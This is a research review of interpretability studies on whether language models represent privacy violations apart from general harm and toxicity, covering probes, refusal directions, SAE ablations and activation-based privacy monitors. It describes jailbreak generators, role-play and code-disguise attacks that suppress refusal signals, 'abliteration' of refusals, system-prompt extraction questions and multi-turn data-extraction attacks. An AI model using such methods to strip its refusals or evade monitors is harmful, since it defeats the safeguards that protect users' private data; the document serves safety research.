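Only a few studies offer direct evidence on whether models represent privacy separately from harm, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a probe for harmful requests did little better than guessing when researchers tested it on requests for private medical data. In another, probes for data theft and surveillance pointed in almost the same direction as probes for weapons and fraud. The results differ partly because the researchers mean different things by a privacy violation. Asking how to steal someone's files resembles asking how to commit other crimes, but asking an AI agent for a patient's medical history can look like ordinary business.

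### Testing a harm probe on requests for private data

The harm probe that missed the medical requests comes from Das and Fioretto. Their AI agent holds a patient's records and answers questions from an insurance agent who is processing a claim. Its instructions allow it to share only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, billing information, latest hospital visit and current conditions.

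The researchers used AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly refines simple attack prompts, to generate ten attacks for each of four forbidden details. They then used it to write requests for permitted details in the same style, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the style of an attack.

The harm probe was trained on 2,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around chatbots' safety training. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the probe's accuracy on the insurance requests was close to 50% in several layers, especially later ones, and never exceeded 65%. The low accuracy doesn't seem to be due to a badly placed threshold, because the probe gave forbidden and permitted requests almost the same average score.

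The probe may still have failed for reasons unrelated to how the model represents privacy. It may have learned to recognise the style of an attack. Both groups of insurance requests share that style, so the probe would treat them alike and be right about half the time. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, made roughly this mistake on the insurance requests. It flagged all the forbidden requests but also 76% of the permitted ones, even with the privacy rules in its instructions.

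The setting may matter too, because the insurance requests come after a long set of safety instructions and the WildJailbreak prompts presumably did not. Putting malware requests into the same insurance conversation would test this. If the harm probe detected those requests but still missed the ones for private data, the setting could not explain the misses.

### Do the privacy probes detect norms or topics?

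Das and Fioretto argue more broadly that models have no universal concept of harmfulness, and that the direction for a privacy violation depends on the context. Their main evidence is the cosine similarity of about 0, mentioned earlier, between the privacy directions for insurance and scheduling. In the scheduling setting, the agent arranges an interview and may reveal only the free slots in a calendar.

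They write the rule for a permitted disclosure as a function:

ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if it is appropriate to disclose detail *a* to someone in role *ρ*, and 0 otherwise

This fits contextual integrity, because the answer depends on both the information and the recipient. But each of the two datasets has only one recipient, an insurance agent or an interviewer, so within a dataset the label depends only on which detail the request is about. A probe can get a perfect score by detecting that the request concerns old medical history, with no information about who may know it.

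If the probes work this way, the insurance direction runs roughly from "policy and current conditions" to "other medical history", and the scheduling direction runs from "free slots" to "busy slots". There is no reason to expect these directions to align, even if the model also has a general concept of privacy.

Another experiment by Das and Fioretto suggests that the probes do work this way. They trained a separate probe for each forbidden detail, using requests that asked for it and general prompts that didn't mention it. The labels didn't indicate whether a request was permitted, so the only information about the norm came from the researchers' choice of which details to include. The combined probe separated forbidden from permitted insurance requests with over 93.5% accuracy in most later layers of Qwen 2.5 32B, and 98.18% in the best one.

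Das and Fioretto see this as a practical advantage because a developer could assemble a privacy filter from ready-made parts. But it weakens the evidence that models represent privacy separately from harm. If the privacy probe mainly detects topics, its success isn't evidence that the model has a concept of privacy. The harm probe's failure is also less surprising, because nobody would expect a harm probe to tell one medical topic from another.

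The cosine of 0 has a further weakness, which is that it could hide a small shared component. Suppose the first of three axes tracks privacy violations in general, the second tracks medical history and the third tracks busy slots:

insurance probe = (1, 7, 0)

scheduling probe = (1, 0, 7)

cosine = 1 / (√50 × √50) = 0.02

Both probes use the general axis, but each gives much more weight to its own topic because that separates its examples more cleanly. Running the insurance probe on scheduling requests would be a better test. If forbidden scheduling requests differ from permitted ones by (1, 0, 7), the insurance probe, with weights (1, 7, 0), scores them 1 point higher (1×1 + 7×0 + 0×7). That could be enough to rank most forbidden requests above permitted ones, if the requests varied little in other ways.

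Das and Fioretto do not report this test. In their appendix on generalisation, they compare the probe's errors on training and test examples from the same dataset, which is not evidence that a probe works in a new setting.

A single probe reached 100% accuracy in several layers on a more varied dataset, built from the 493 situations in PrivacyLens. This seems to contradict the idea that every context needs its own direction, but the probe may have learned to recognise the prompts, because the dataset pairs the same 200 prompts with all 493 situations.

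The simplest improvement would be to change the recipient. If the patient's doctor asked for the same medical history, the request would become appropriate while its topic stayed the same. The combined topic probe would then fail, and any probe that still worked would have to use the relation between the detail and the person asking.

### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

The best-known evidence for a shared signal comes from Shah and colleagues. Their 55 kinds of harmful request come from CategoricalHarmfulQA (CatQA), a dataset with 11 categories of five subcategories each. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the subcategories under "privacy violation" as data theft, surveillance, doxxing, deepfake creation, and tracking and location monitoring. All five involve a user who wants help violating someone's privacy, rather than a model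 that reveals too much.

Shah and colleagues trained one probe per subcategory on Llama-3.1-8B. They mainly used the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, because this worked better than the residual stream. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy. In all but one layer, the dominant direction mentioned earlier accounts for at least 95% of the variation in their weights.

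The 55 probes were also sorted into clusters, which were then compared with the dataset's categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The privacy probes therefore don't seem to form a group of their own, which is what we would expect if the model treated privacy violations as one more kind of harm.

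The weakness is the comparison text. Each probe was trained to separate ten harmful prompts from CatQA from ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. All 55 probes can therefore reflect any difference between the two datasets, including length, phrasing and unusual subject matter.

We can estimate how much of the 95% a shared baseline would produce by itself. If 55 directions have equal length and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the main direction accounts for this share of the variation:

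share = (1 + 54c) / 55

As explained earlier, subtracting the same baseline from unrelated groups can give a cosine of 0.5, which would make the share 28/55, or 51%. A share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. The shared baseline therefore can't explain the result by itself, and the probes must have much more in common.

The direction these probes share may still not represent harm. CatQA's 55 subcategories include tax planning, retirement planning and lobbying, which it counts as sensitive areas for a chatbot, and a direction shared by probes for retirement planning and weapon making is unlikely to represent danger. It could reflect the form of the prompts, for example if CatQA mostly contains questions, as its name suggests, while Alpaca mostly contains instructions.

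Shah and colleagues' own checks support this suspicion. They scored individual words from 300 prompts and listed the ten that each of several probes rated highest. The lists for data theft and weapons share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The list for racial hate, taken from the same layer as the one for data theft, shares no words with it, which is odd if the probes are nearly parallel. In another test, "confidential" got a harm score of 0.81 in a sentence about a club that shares its secret recipe only with trained members, even though that is an appropriate flow of information.

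The probes also did poorly on unfamiliar data, averaging 65% accuracy on HarmBench requests and ordinary maths problems when combined into a single harm detector. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. Much of the information that separates these prompts therefore lies outside those directions, and some of it could be specific to privacy.

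### What remains after removing general harm

Park and colleagues used the same 11 categories but avoided the baseline problem with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In one privacy pair, the harmful request is how to secretly copy a coworker's private files from a shared computer, and the harmless one is how to back up one's own files from a shared computer. They built 100 pairs for each category, with 20 from each subcategory, and another 100 from all categories together. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

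In three chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each category and one for general harm. They then removed the general harm direction from each category's direction, as in ablation. The remainder, which they call the category residual, is perpendicular to the general harm direction.

To find out what a residual represents, they gave the model harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm. They added the residual to the instruction's activations and counted how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". If the privacy residual represented only the subject of privacy, adding it should not make the model judge an instruction harmful.

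In all three models, the privacy residual made harmless instructions seem harmful somewhat more often. Its effect was small, similar to the effects of the residuals for child abuse, physical harm and illegal activity. The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects, while those for the other categories, including fraud and malware, had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points and the illegal-activity residual raised it by 5.1.

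The model may represent something about privacy violations that general harm leaves out, and this extra part may contribute to its judgement of harm. Measurement error is another possible explanation. If the estimated general harm direction is at an angle θ to the true one, a share sin²θ of the true general harm stays in the residual, which is a quarter at 30 degrees. Error alone doesn't easily explain why the categories rank in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. But it could account for an effect as small as the one for privacy, and Park and colleagues did not compare these effects with those of random directions.

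The researchers did use random directions in a second experiment, which tested whether the residuals stay separate from general harm in later layers. They added either a residual or a random direction at one layer, then measured how closely later activations aligned with general harm. Most residuals increased this alignment more than the random directions did, even though both were perpendicular to general harm when added.

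This resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal, where ablating one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. If the same holds for privacy, the model may first form a privacy-specific signal for a request to copy a coworker's files, then convert part of it into a general harm signal, so the two signals would be distinguishable but not independent. However, the additions were large, up to 60% of the length of the original activation, and their effects may not reflect what happens in normal use.

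### How general is the harm signal?

Comparing privacy with harm requires a reliable harm signal. Llorente-Saguer provides some of the best evidence that a fairly general one exists. The direction he fitted in each of 12 small models, described earlier, separated new harmful requests from harmless prompts that look similar, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. It was also about 82 degrees from the main axis along which ordinary prompts vary, so it doesn't simply track that variation.

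*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks how a harm signal develops across layers by measuring the cosine between the last token's activation and a harm direction learned separately for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts score near zero until about the eighth layer, rise steadily through the middle layers, and reach 0.4 or more near the end. Ordinary prompts stay near zero on average. The same pattern appears in three other model families and across varied kinds of harm.

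These results make it plausible that different harmful requests share a signal, but they concern what a user asks for. Llorente-Saguer's test data contains no pairs of appropriate and inappropriate disclosures. Researchers could easily run his direction on the doctor's two conversations about a patient's depression, one with a specialist and one at a dinner party. If both conversations got the same score, that would be better evidence of separateness than the insurance test, because his direction has already worked on new kinds of harmful request.

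His results also show how a removal test could fail. He removed a harm direction fitted at the last token, then tried to detect harm from the highest values across all tokens of the unformatted prompt. Removing the direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01. A researcher who removed this direction and then trained a privacy probe on the highest values would have removed almost none of the harm signal available to the probe.

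Instruction training can also change a model's harm direction. In Gemma-3, the directions before and after instruction training were 73 degrees apart, compared with 17 to 39 degrees in three other families. Privacy and harm directions should therefore be compared within the same version of the same model. Das and Fioretto ran their harm probe on GPT-OSS but compared insurance with scheduling on Qwen, so the evidence for the two parts of their argument comes from different models.

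Researchers also need to specify which harm signal they are comparing with privacy, because a privacy signal could be close to one harm signal and far from another. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports only weak cosine similarity between directions for harmfulness, read from the user's instruction, and directions for whether an attack succeeds, read after the instruction.

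### When privacy gets worse and harm does not

A model's behaviour can provide evidence about whether it represents privacy separately from harm, even without a probe. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on either emotional conversations or customer support chats, with no malicious examples. Accuracy on PrivacyLens, where the models had to choose the appropriate action, then fell by 17% to 24% relative to the original models, depending on the model and the data. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, and general knowledge held steady or improved.

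Training on school maths problems reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by only 1.7%, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. In a more controlled experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models on two sets of responses to the same office tasks, one in which the assistant used emails and files without asking and one in which it asked for permission first. Both sets of responses solved the tasks equally well. Training on the first set reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by an average of 70%, while training on the second reduced it by less than 1.5%.

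This is half of a double dissociation. The missing half would be a change that makes a model help with malicious tasks while its handling of private information stays the same. Without it, a single signal for caution could explain the results. Suppose a model declines whenever caution exceeds 2:

| | Caution before fine-tuning | Caution after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for malware** | 10 | 8 |
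| **Request for a friend's diagnosis** | 3 | 1 |

Fine-tuning lowers the model's caution by the same amount in both cases, but its behavior changes only in the privacy case, where it discloses the diagnosis. AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious, so a model could lose a lot of caution before its score changed. A fairer comparison would use harmful requests that the original model only just refuses.

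Goel and colleagues also examined a model's internal representations. Fine-tuning damaged the privacy representations, which they locate in late layers, more than the features the model needs for ordinary tasks, so general deterioration is unlikely to explain the damage. Repeating the analysis with a harm direction would show whether the damage is specific to privacy or affects safety more widely.

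### Privacy and toxicity

There is much less evidence on toxicity. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to comparing privacy and toxicity directly in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, which predates most of the work described here. They studied 360 snapshots of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved during its initial training. They trained linear probes for privacy, toxicity and three other properties on the last token's activation at each layer of each snapshot.

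The privacy data combined ConfAIde's Tier 2 with examples that GPT-4 wrote from Solove's taxonomy. The toxicity data came from ToxiGen, which contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Much of the toxicity is implicit, so a probe can't rely only on slurs. Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

Qian and colleagues could have compared the privacy and toxicity directions, but they reported only how accurately each probe detected its own property. They did not report the cosine similarity between the two directions or test either probe on the other's data. Similar accuracy curves do not show whether the directions are related, since any two properties that a model learns early could produce them. The researchers noted that many pairs of properties remained unstudied.

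Their steering experiments provide indirect evidence. They steered the finished chatbot, AmberChat, with two truthfulness vectors, one taken from the chatbot itself and one from a snapshot halfway through training.

| | Toxic responses | Accuracy on ConfAIde |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.2% | 50.6% |
| Truthfulness vector from AmberChat | 3.2% | 51.9% |
| Truthfulness vector from the snapshot | 3.6% | 61.8% |

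Both vectors reduced toxicity by a similar amount, but only one clearly improved the privacy judgements, which suggests that toxicity and privacy judgement can change separately. However, the toxicity score measures what the model writes, while the privacy score measures its answers to two-choice questions. AmberChat's initial accuracy on these questions was also close to chance. Steering for fairness did not change it at all, perhaps because the model was giving nearly the same answer to every question.

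A future comparison would also have to choose a toxicity direction carefully. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) identifies several distinct toxic directions across the layers of GPT-2, an older model. Some in the middle layers correspond to swear words, while some in the first and last layers correspond to ordinary words or single letters. A privacy direction could be perpendicular to the swearing direction and still overlap with one for contempt towards a group. Removing a single toxic direction might also leave much of the toxicity signal in place.

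### Which of the four tests researchers have run

The table applies the four tests described earlier to the available studies.

| Test | Privacy and general harm | Privacy and toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-detection** | Das and Fioretto ran a harm probe on privacy requests, but not a privacy probe on harmful requests. | No published test found |
| **Alignment** | Shah and colleagues compared probes for privacy offences with probes for other harms, using a shared baseline. | Only indirectly, since the same 55 probes include racial hate and cyberbullying |
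| **Removal** | Park and colleagues removed general harm from a privacy direction and steered with the rest, but trained no new privacy probe. | No published test found |
| **Double dissociation** | Goel and colleagues found one half of the pattern, using fine-tuning instead of ablation. | No published test found |

Researchers have run part of each test for general harm, but no study has completed any of the tests with inappropriate disclosures as the privacy examples. Researchers have barely begun the same tests for toxicity.

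Much of the material for a better comparison already exists. Wang and colleagues have matched pairs of appropriate and inappropriate disclosures, Park and colleagues have matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and both groups used Qwen2.5-7B. However, Wang and colleagues read the activations at the end of a judgement template, while Park and colleagues read them at the end of the user's instruction. Someone would need to extract both directions again at the same point, then run each probe on the other group's examples.

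## Refusing to disclose and refusing to do harm

Even if a model distinguishes privacy violations from other harms, it may refuse both kinds of request in the same way. A chatbot might answer "Sorry, I can't help with that" to someone who asks for malware and to someone who asks for a stranger's medical diagnosis.

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and a confidentiality score. A later layer adds them up, and the model refuses if the total is above 2.

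| | Malware (harm 5, confidentiality 0) | Diagnosis (harm 0, confidentiality 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **No ablation** | Total 5, refuses | Total 3, refuses |
| **Ablate the harm score** | Total 0, answers | Total 3, refuses |
| **Ablate the confidentiality score** | Total 5, refuses | Total 0, answers |
| **Ablate the total** | Answers | Answers |

In the same model, researchers will find separate mechanisms if they ablate the two scores and a shared mechanism if they ablate the total.

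### From one refusal direction to two signals

Early evidence suggested that a single mechanism controls refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, a direction was computed by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones, measured just before the reply. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Others soon used the method, under the name "abliteration", to strip refusals from open-weight models.

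Such a direction may mix harm with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by also testing harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's representations of the accepted harmful instructions resembled those of other harmful instructions. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, they resembled those of harmless instructions that the model had accepted. The model therefore seems to represent harm at the earlier position and its decision whether to refuse at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

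Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. Like Park and colleagues, they asked models whether an instruction could cause harm. When the instruction was to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the instruction was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Adding a direction that represented harm would not make a model deny that a bomb could cause harm, so the refusal direction apparently pushes the model towards negative replies regardless of how harmful it judges the request to be. In an online discussion of the result, Zhao and colleagues agreed that this effect may be shallower than a real decision not to answer.

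Dong and colleagues' probes for system-prompt leaks read the last token of the input, so they may detect this later refusal signal rather than anything about confidentiality.

How distinct the two signals look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers. Four other model families showed a similar structure. Comparing privacy and refusal in a single layer could therefore be misleading.

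Chua and colleagues also found that attacks get past a model's refusals in different ways. A role-play attack called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both. Privacy attacks might divide in the same way, with some suppressing the model's signal that a disclosure is inappropriate and others suppressing only the refusal.

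### Refusing requests to violate privacy

Zhao and colleagues report that the harm direction can differ between kinds of risk, whereas the refusal direction changes less. A model that recognizes each kind of risk separately but refuses them through a shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but they do not single out privacy in their summary of the result.

A forum post, *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, does include a privacy category. It describes refusal directions for five kinds of request in Llama-2-7b-chat, each computed from 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts. The direction for privacy breaches had these cosines with the other four:

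| Other category | Cosine with privacy breach |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.71 |
| Cybercrime | 0.34 |
| Weapons | 0.32 |

Oddly, the privacy direction is much closer to the self-harm direction than to the cybercrime direction. This may be because the experimenters took each direction from the layer where it worked best, which was between layers 10 and 12. If the privacy, fraud and self-harm directions came from one layer and the other two from another, the grouping might reflect differences between layers more than between kinds of harm. The experimenters also did not test whether ablating the privacy direction affected the other refusals.

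In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues followed seven categories of harmful request through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished chatbot. Privacy was the clearest outlier throughout, whereas Shah and colleagues found 55 probes that were nearly parallel. Privacy moved somewhat closer to general harm when the model learned to follow instructions. Models usually learn to refuse at about this stage, so the training may have tied privacy violations to the same refusal response as other harms.

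However, privacy was already separate in the version saved before training, which could not have had a concept of privacy. That initial difference must have come from the prompts' wording or form, and some of the later difference may have too.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of refusals. Their 11 categories include dangerous requests, requests that a model lacks the ability or information to fulfil, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The cosines between the directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. These values are hard to interpret because of the shared baseline discussed earlier, so the interventions are more informative.

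Steering had much the same effect along all 11 directions, but the similarity depended on the strength. At a strength of 10, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. At 30, the range widened to 38% to 82%. At the full strength of 100, the model refused 88% to 100% of harmless prompts and nearly all harmful ones, so part of the similarity there arises because it refuses almost everything.

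The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals such as "I'm an AI and can't do that", even when the request was for help with a crime. The directions for dangerous requests mostly produced refusals that mentioned harm or the law. If a direction for privacy refusals behaved similarly, strengthening it might make a chatbot refuse every request and cite confidentiality as the reason.

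Ablation gave different results. Removing the direction for any one category from Gemma turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. The headline figure for a direction built from a mixture of categories was 81%, but according to the appendix, that was the best run among several recipes, and drawing prompts evenly from all 11 categories gave an average of about 46%. Evidently, adding a direction can cause refusals even if it isn't the one the model relies on to refuse.

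Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a core of SAE features common to all 11 categories, plus features for particular topics and refusal styles. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. In layer 20 of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. They also report that all 11 lists shared 893, which is impossible if two of them shared only 767.

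Even the correct overlap may overstate how much the refusals have in common. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used an SAE of the same size on the same layer, and only about 91 of its features are typically active on a token. So a list of 1,000 features probably includes many that hardly distinguish refusals from answers, and those could be the same in every list.

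None of the 11 categories is about privacy. Some privacy requests may appear under crimes and torts, a category taken from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which sorts unsafe requests into 44 classes. Joad and colleagues took ten prompts from each class, and 190 of the prompts fall under crimes and torts, so that category covers 19 classes. Even if one of these classes were about privacy, it would supply, on average, fewer than two of the 32 prompts used to find the direction.

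The SAE analysis includes a feature labelled "Malware and doxxing requests". But when the researchers labelled the same feature using requests the model cannot fulfil, the label was "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media".

### System prompts and harmful requests

Khindkar and Povarova's experiment is the closest available comparison between refusing to disclose and refusing to do harm. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT harmful requests, such as how to make sarin gas, and questions about itself, such as "What is your exact system prompt right now?" The model refused both kinds. They used ordinary questions, such as why the moon affects tides, as the baseline.

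They found two directions in layer 20, one separating harmful requests from ordinary questions and the other separating questions about the model from ordinary questions. To find each direction, they used ten prompts of each kind to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. The cosine between the directions was 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

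The two directions share a baseline, which would tend to raise their cosine, so the measured value is fairly good evidence that they differ. But the highest cosine we could expect may be well below 1. A second harm direction, computed from the same prompts using a difference of means, had a cosine of only 0.68 with the first.

They then ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on one kind of prompt than on ordinary questions, and ablated the top 250. The table shows how often the model refused.

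| | Harmful requests | Questions about the model | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No ablation** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **Ablate 250 harm features** | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| **Ablate 250 self-reference features** | 95% | 35% | 0% |

This is the pattern of a double dissociation, which no other study described here has found for anything resembling confidentiality. However, each category had at most 20 test prompts, so the drop from 100% to 95% is a difference of one refusal.

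Ablating 250 random features changed nothing, but that is a weak control. About 91 of the SAE's 16,384 features are active on a given token, so a random set of 250 would contain only 1.4 active features on average (250 × 91 / 16,384). A better control would ablate features that are just as active but unrelated to either kind of refusal.

### Did the model disclose anything?

The percentages in the table come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, and by its judgments the effect on questions about the model was much smaller. Before the self-reference features were ablated, 65% of those answers were outright refusals and 35% were deflections, in which the model changed the subject or talked around the question. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and only 10% were neither.

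The judge also rated how far the model complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. Ablating the harm features raised the rating for harmful requests by 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.50. Ablating the self-reference features raised the rating for questions about the model by 0.20, and the interval, −0.15 to 0.55, includes zero. This second ablation clearly changed how the model declined, but there is little evidence that it made the model reveal more.

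The model may have had nothing to reveal, so some of these "refusals" may have been truthful statements that it could not provide what was asked. Khindkar and Povarova don't appear to have given the model a secret system prompt, and some of their questions ask for things a model would be unlikely to know, such as every test prompt used during its training. In one unedited answer, the model explains that it has no hidden instructions in the usual sense.

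*Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs* has a similar weakness. Ablating a direction for dangerous requests made Llama 2 answer them, but the model still refused to reveal the "secret refusal keywords" in its system prompt, though those keywords may never have existed.

A further problem is that every question in the self-reference group is about the model. The features may respond to that subject rather than to confidentiality. Of the 15 highest-ranked, two concern the attributes of AI models or policy commitments, and six concern the form of questions and answers. A fairer test would vary the subject and the secrecy independently:

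| | Confidential | Not confidential |
|---|---|---|
| **About the model** | "Print your system prompt", when the developer has forbidden it | "Which company trained you?" |
| **About someone else** | "What is Maria's diagnosis?", from a stranger | "When does Maria's clinic open?" |

Ablating confidentiality features should affect only the answers in the left-hand column, while ablating self-reference features should affect only those in the top row, including the answer to the harmless question about who trained the model.

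### Where the two kinds of refusal may meet

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations in an earlier layer, 9, and a later one, 31. In layer 9, ablating the harm features had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests. In layer 31, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with questions about the model by 0.65. The interval for the second figure runs from 0.05 to 1.35, so the effect on questions about the model could be very small.

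They conclude that the model probably has two independent refusal circuits, since the two sets of features matter at different depths. But the layer 31 result fits at least as well with both kinds of refusal sharing a final stage. The highest-ranked harm features in that layer concern apologies and safety warnings, which a model might use in any refusal. In that case, removing them would be like ablating the total in the malware and diagnosis example, and the layer 20 experiment would be like ablating the two scores.

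Another of their experiments also suggests that the two kinds of refusal overlap. They added the harm direction, computed as a difference of means, while the model responded to ten questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but terms such as "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength gave at most 2.16. When asked for its system prompt, the model now replied that sharing it would be "irresponsible and harmful". The later layers evidently use the harm signal to word a refusal, even when the question is not dangerous.

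The influence was much weaker the other way. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. If the self-reference direction represents confidentiality, a model might be more likely to explain a privacy refusal in terms of harm than a harm refusal in terms of privacy. An auditor who reads the explanation could then mistake one kind of refusal for the other.

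It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that models recognize privacy and harm separately, then refuse in partly the same way, but the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment on one family of models. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a follow-up to the Llama 2 experiments, leans towards treating refusal as several entangled components. It also notes that directions can differ geometrically without having different causes.

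Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer in 70% of ConfAIde's Tier 3 stories, in which one character has confided a secret to another. A direct test would be to ablate the ordinary refusal direction and run these stories again. If the model then revealed the secrets, it would have been protecting them through the same mechanism it uses to decline harmful requests. If it answered without revealing them, it would have some way of protecting them that does not depend on refusing.

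## Using internal signals to monitor for privacy violations

Because models don't always refuse when they should, a developer may want a separate monitor that reads a model's activations as the model runs and intervenes when it detects a problem. A privacy monitor has to intervene before the model reveals the information, because a disclosure can't be undone once, for example, an insurer has learned someone's diagnosis. It must also allow legitimate disclosures, and ideally it would work in contexts its developers did not foresee.

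Some monitors look for inappropriate requests, such as an insurance agent trying to get old medical records. Others look for inappropriate disclosures, which can follow an innocent request. For example, if someone asks an assistant to tell the team about a change of shifts, the assistant might add that a colleague is in hospital. Das and Fioretto's NeuroFilter checks requests, while a newer system, PrivGate, is aimed at disclosures.

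### Scoring a single message

NeuroFilter's detector for single messages is a logistic regression probe. When a user sends a message, the detector takes the activation *a* at the last token, in a layer chosen beforehand, and computes a projection score:

s = a · w

The weights *w* come from training on forbidden and permitted requests. If the score *s* = *w* · *a* reaches a threshold τ, the system stops the agent before it writes anything and returns a refusal. With *a* = (3, 4), *w* = (2, −1) and τ = 1, the score is 3×2 − 4×1 = 2, so the system would refuse.

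The training labels classify requests by what the sender is trying to obtain, so a forbidden request counts as an attack even if the agent would have refused it. The detector's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many leaks it prevents.

### Following a conversation

An attacker can also approach a secret gradually, through questions that look harmless one at a time. NeuroFilter's other detector therefore follows how the activation changes over a conversation. Let *a*ₜ be the activation after turn *t*, which reflects everything the user has written so far. Das and Fioretto call the change from one turn to the next the activation velocity:

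vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

They train a linear probe on the velocities from attacks and ordinary conversations, which gives a new set of weights *w*. The cumulative activation drift adds up the scores of all turns so far:

Cₜ = v₁ · w + v₂ · w + … + vₜ · w

The system flags the conversation once *C*ₜ exceeds a threshold. In this example, *w* is (1, 0.5), the threshold is 4 and the conversation starts at (1, 2).

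| Turn | Activation | Velocity | Score for this turn | Cumulative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 5 (flagged) |

No turn scores more than 2, but the total passes the threshold at turn 3.

The velocities are less important than they seem, because the intermediate activations cancel when we add them up:

Cₜ = (aₜ − a₀) · w

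In the example, (5, 4) − (1, 2) = (4, 2), which also scores 5. As Das and Fioretto acknowledge, the drift depends only on the conversation's starting and current activations. In use, the detector is an ordinary linear probe on the current activation minus the starting activation. The subtraction may still help, since it could cancel out information specific to one patient's records.

Using velocities affects how the probe learns its weights. Das and Fioretto compared the velocity probe with one trained directly on the total displacement. The displacement probe made no errors on attacks like those in its training data but missed two of an unfamiliar kind. The velocity probe caught all the unfamiliar attacks and raised one false alarm. They call this result preliminary, and they do not appear to have run the single-message probe on the same conversations, so it is unclear how much it helps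 to track the drift.

### Results on insurance conversations

The conversations come from CMPL, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), in which an attacking language model plays an insurance agent and tries to extract forbidden details about a patient. A detail counts as leaked if a judging model is nearly certain that the replies revealed it, or if the attacker can correctly infer it from them. A filter that only searched the replies for the diagnosis would miss the inferred leaks.

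Das and Fioretto describe 80 attack and ordinary conversations of 20 turns each. Their total of 1,600 turns implies 80 conversations altogether, not 80 of each kind. They used half for training and half for testing, so the test set probably contained about 20 attacks and 20 ordinary conversations. On GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the detector flagged every attack within three turns. When they repeated the split ten times for the first two models, it needed two to four turns.

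The reported false-positive rate for Qwen is 0.05%. This is probably a fraction that should read 5%, since one false alarm in 20 ordinary conversations is 5%. On GPT-OSS, the detector flagged 10% of ordinary conversations at the second turn.

Flagging a gradual attack by turn three of 20 is useful but a little suspicious, because the attacker may not have asked for anything forbidden by then. The probe may instead be responding to a manipulative tone or the way the conversation opens. Das and Fioretto matched the style of forbidden and permitted requests in their single-message data, but they don't describe doing so for conversations. They could test this with conversations in which an equally pushy insurance agent seeks only permitted details.

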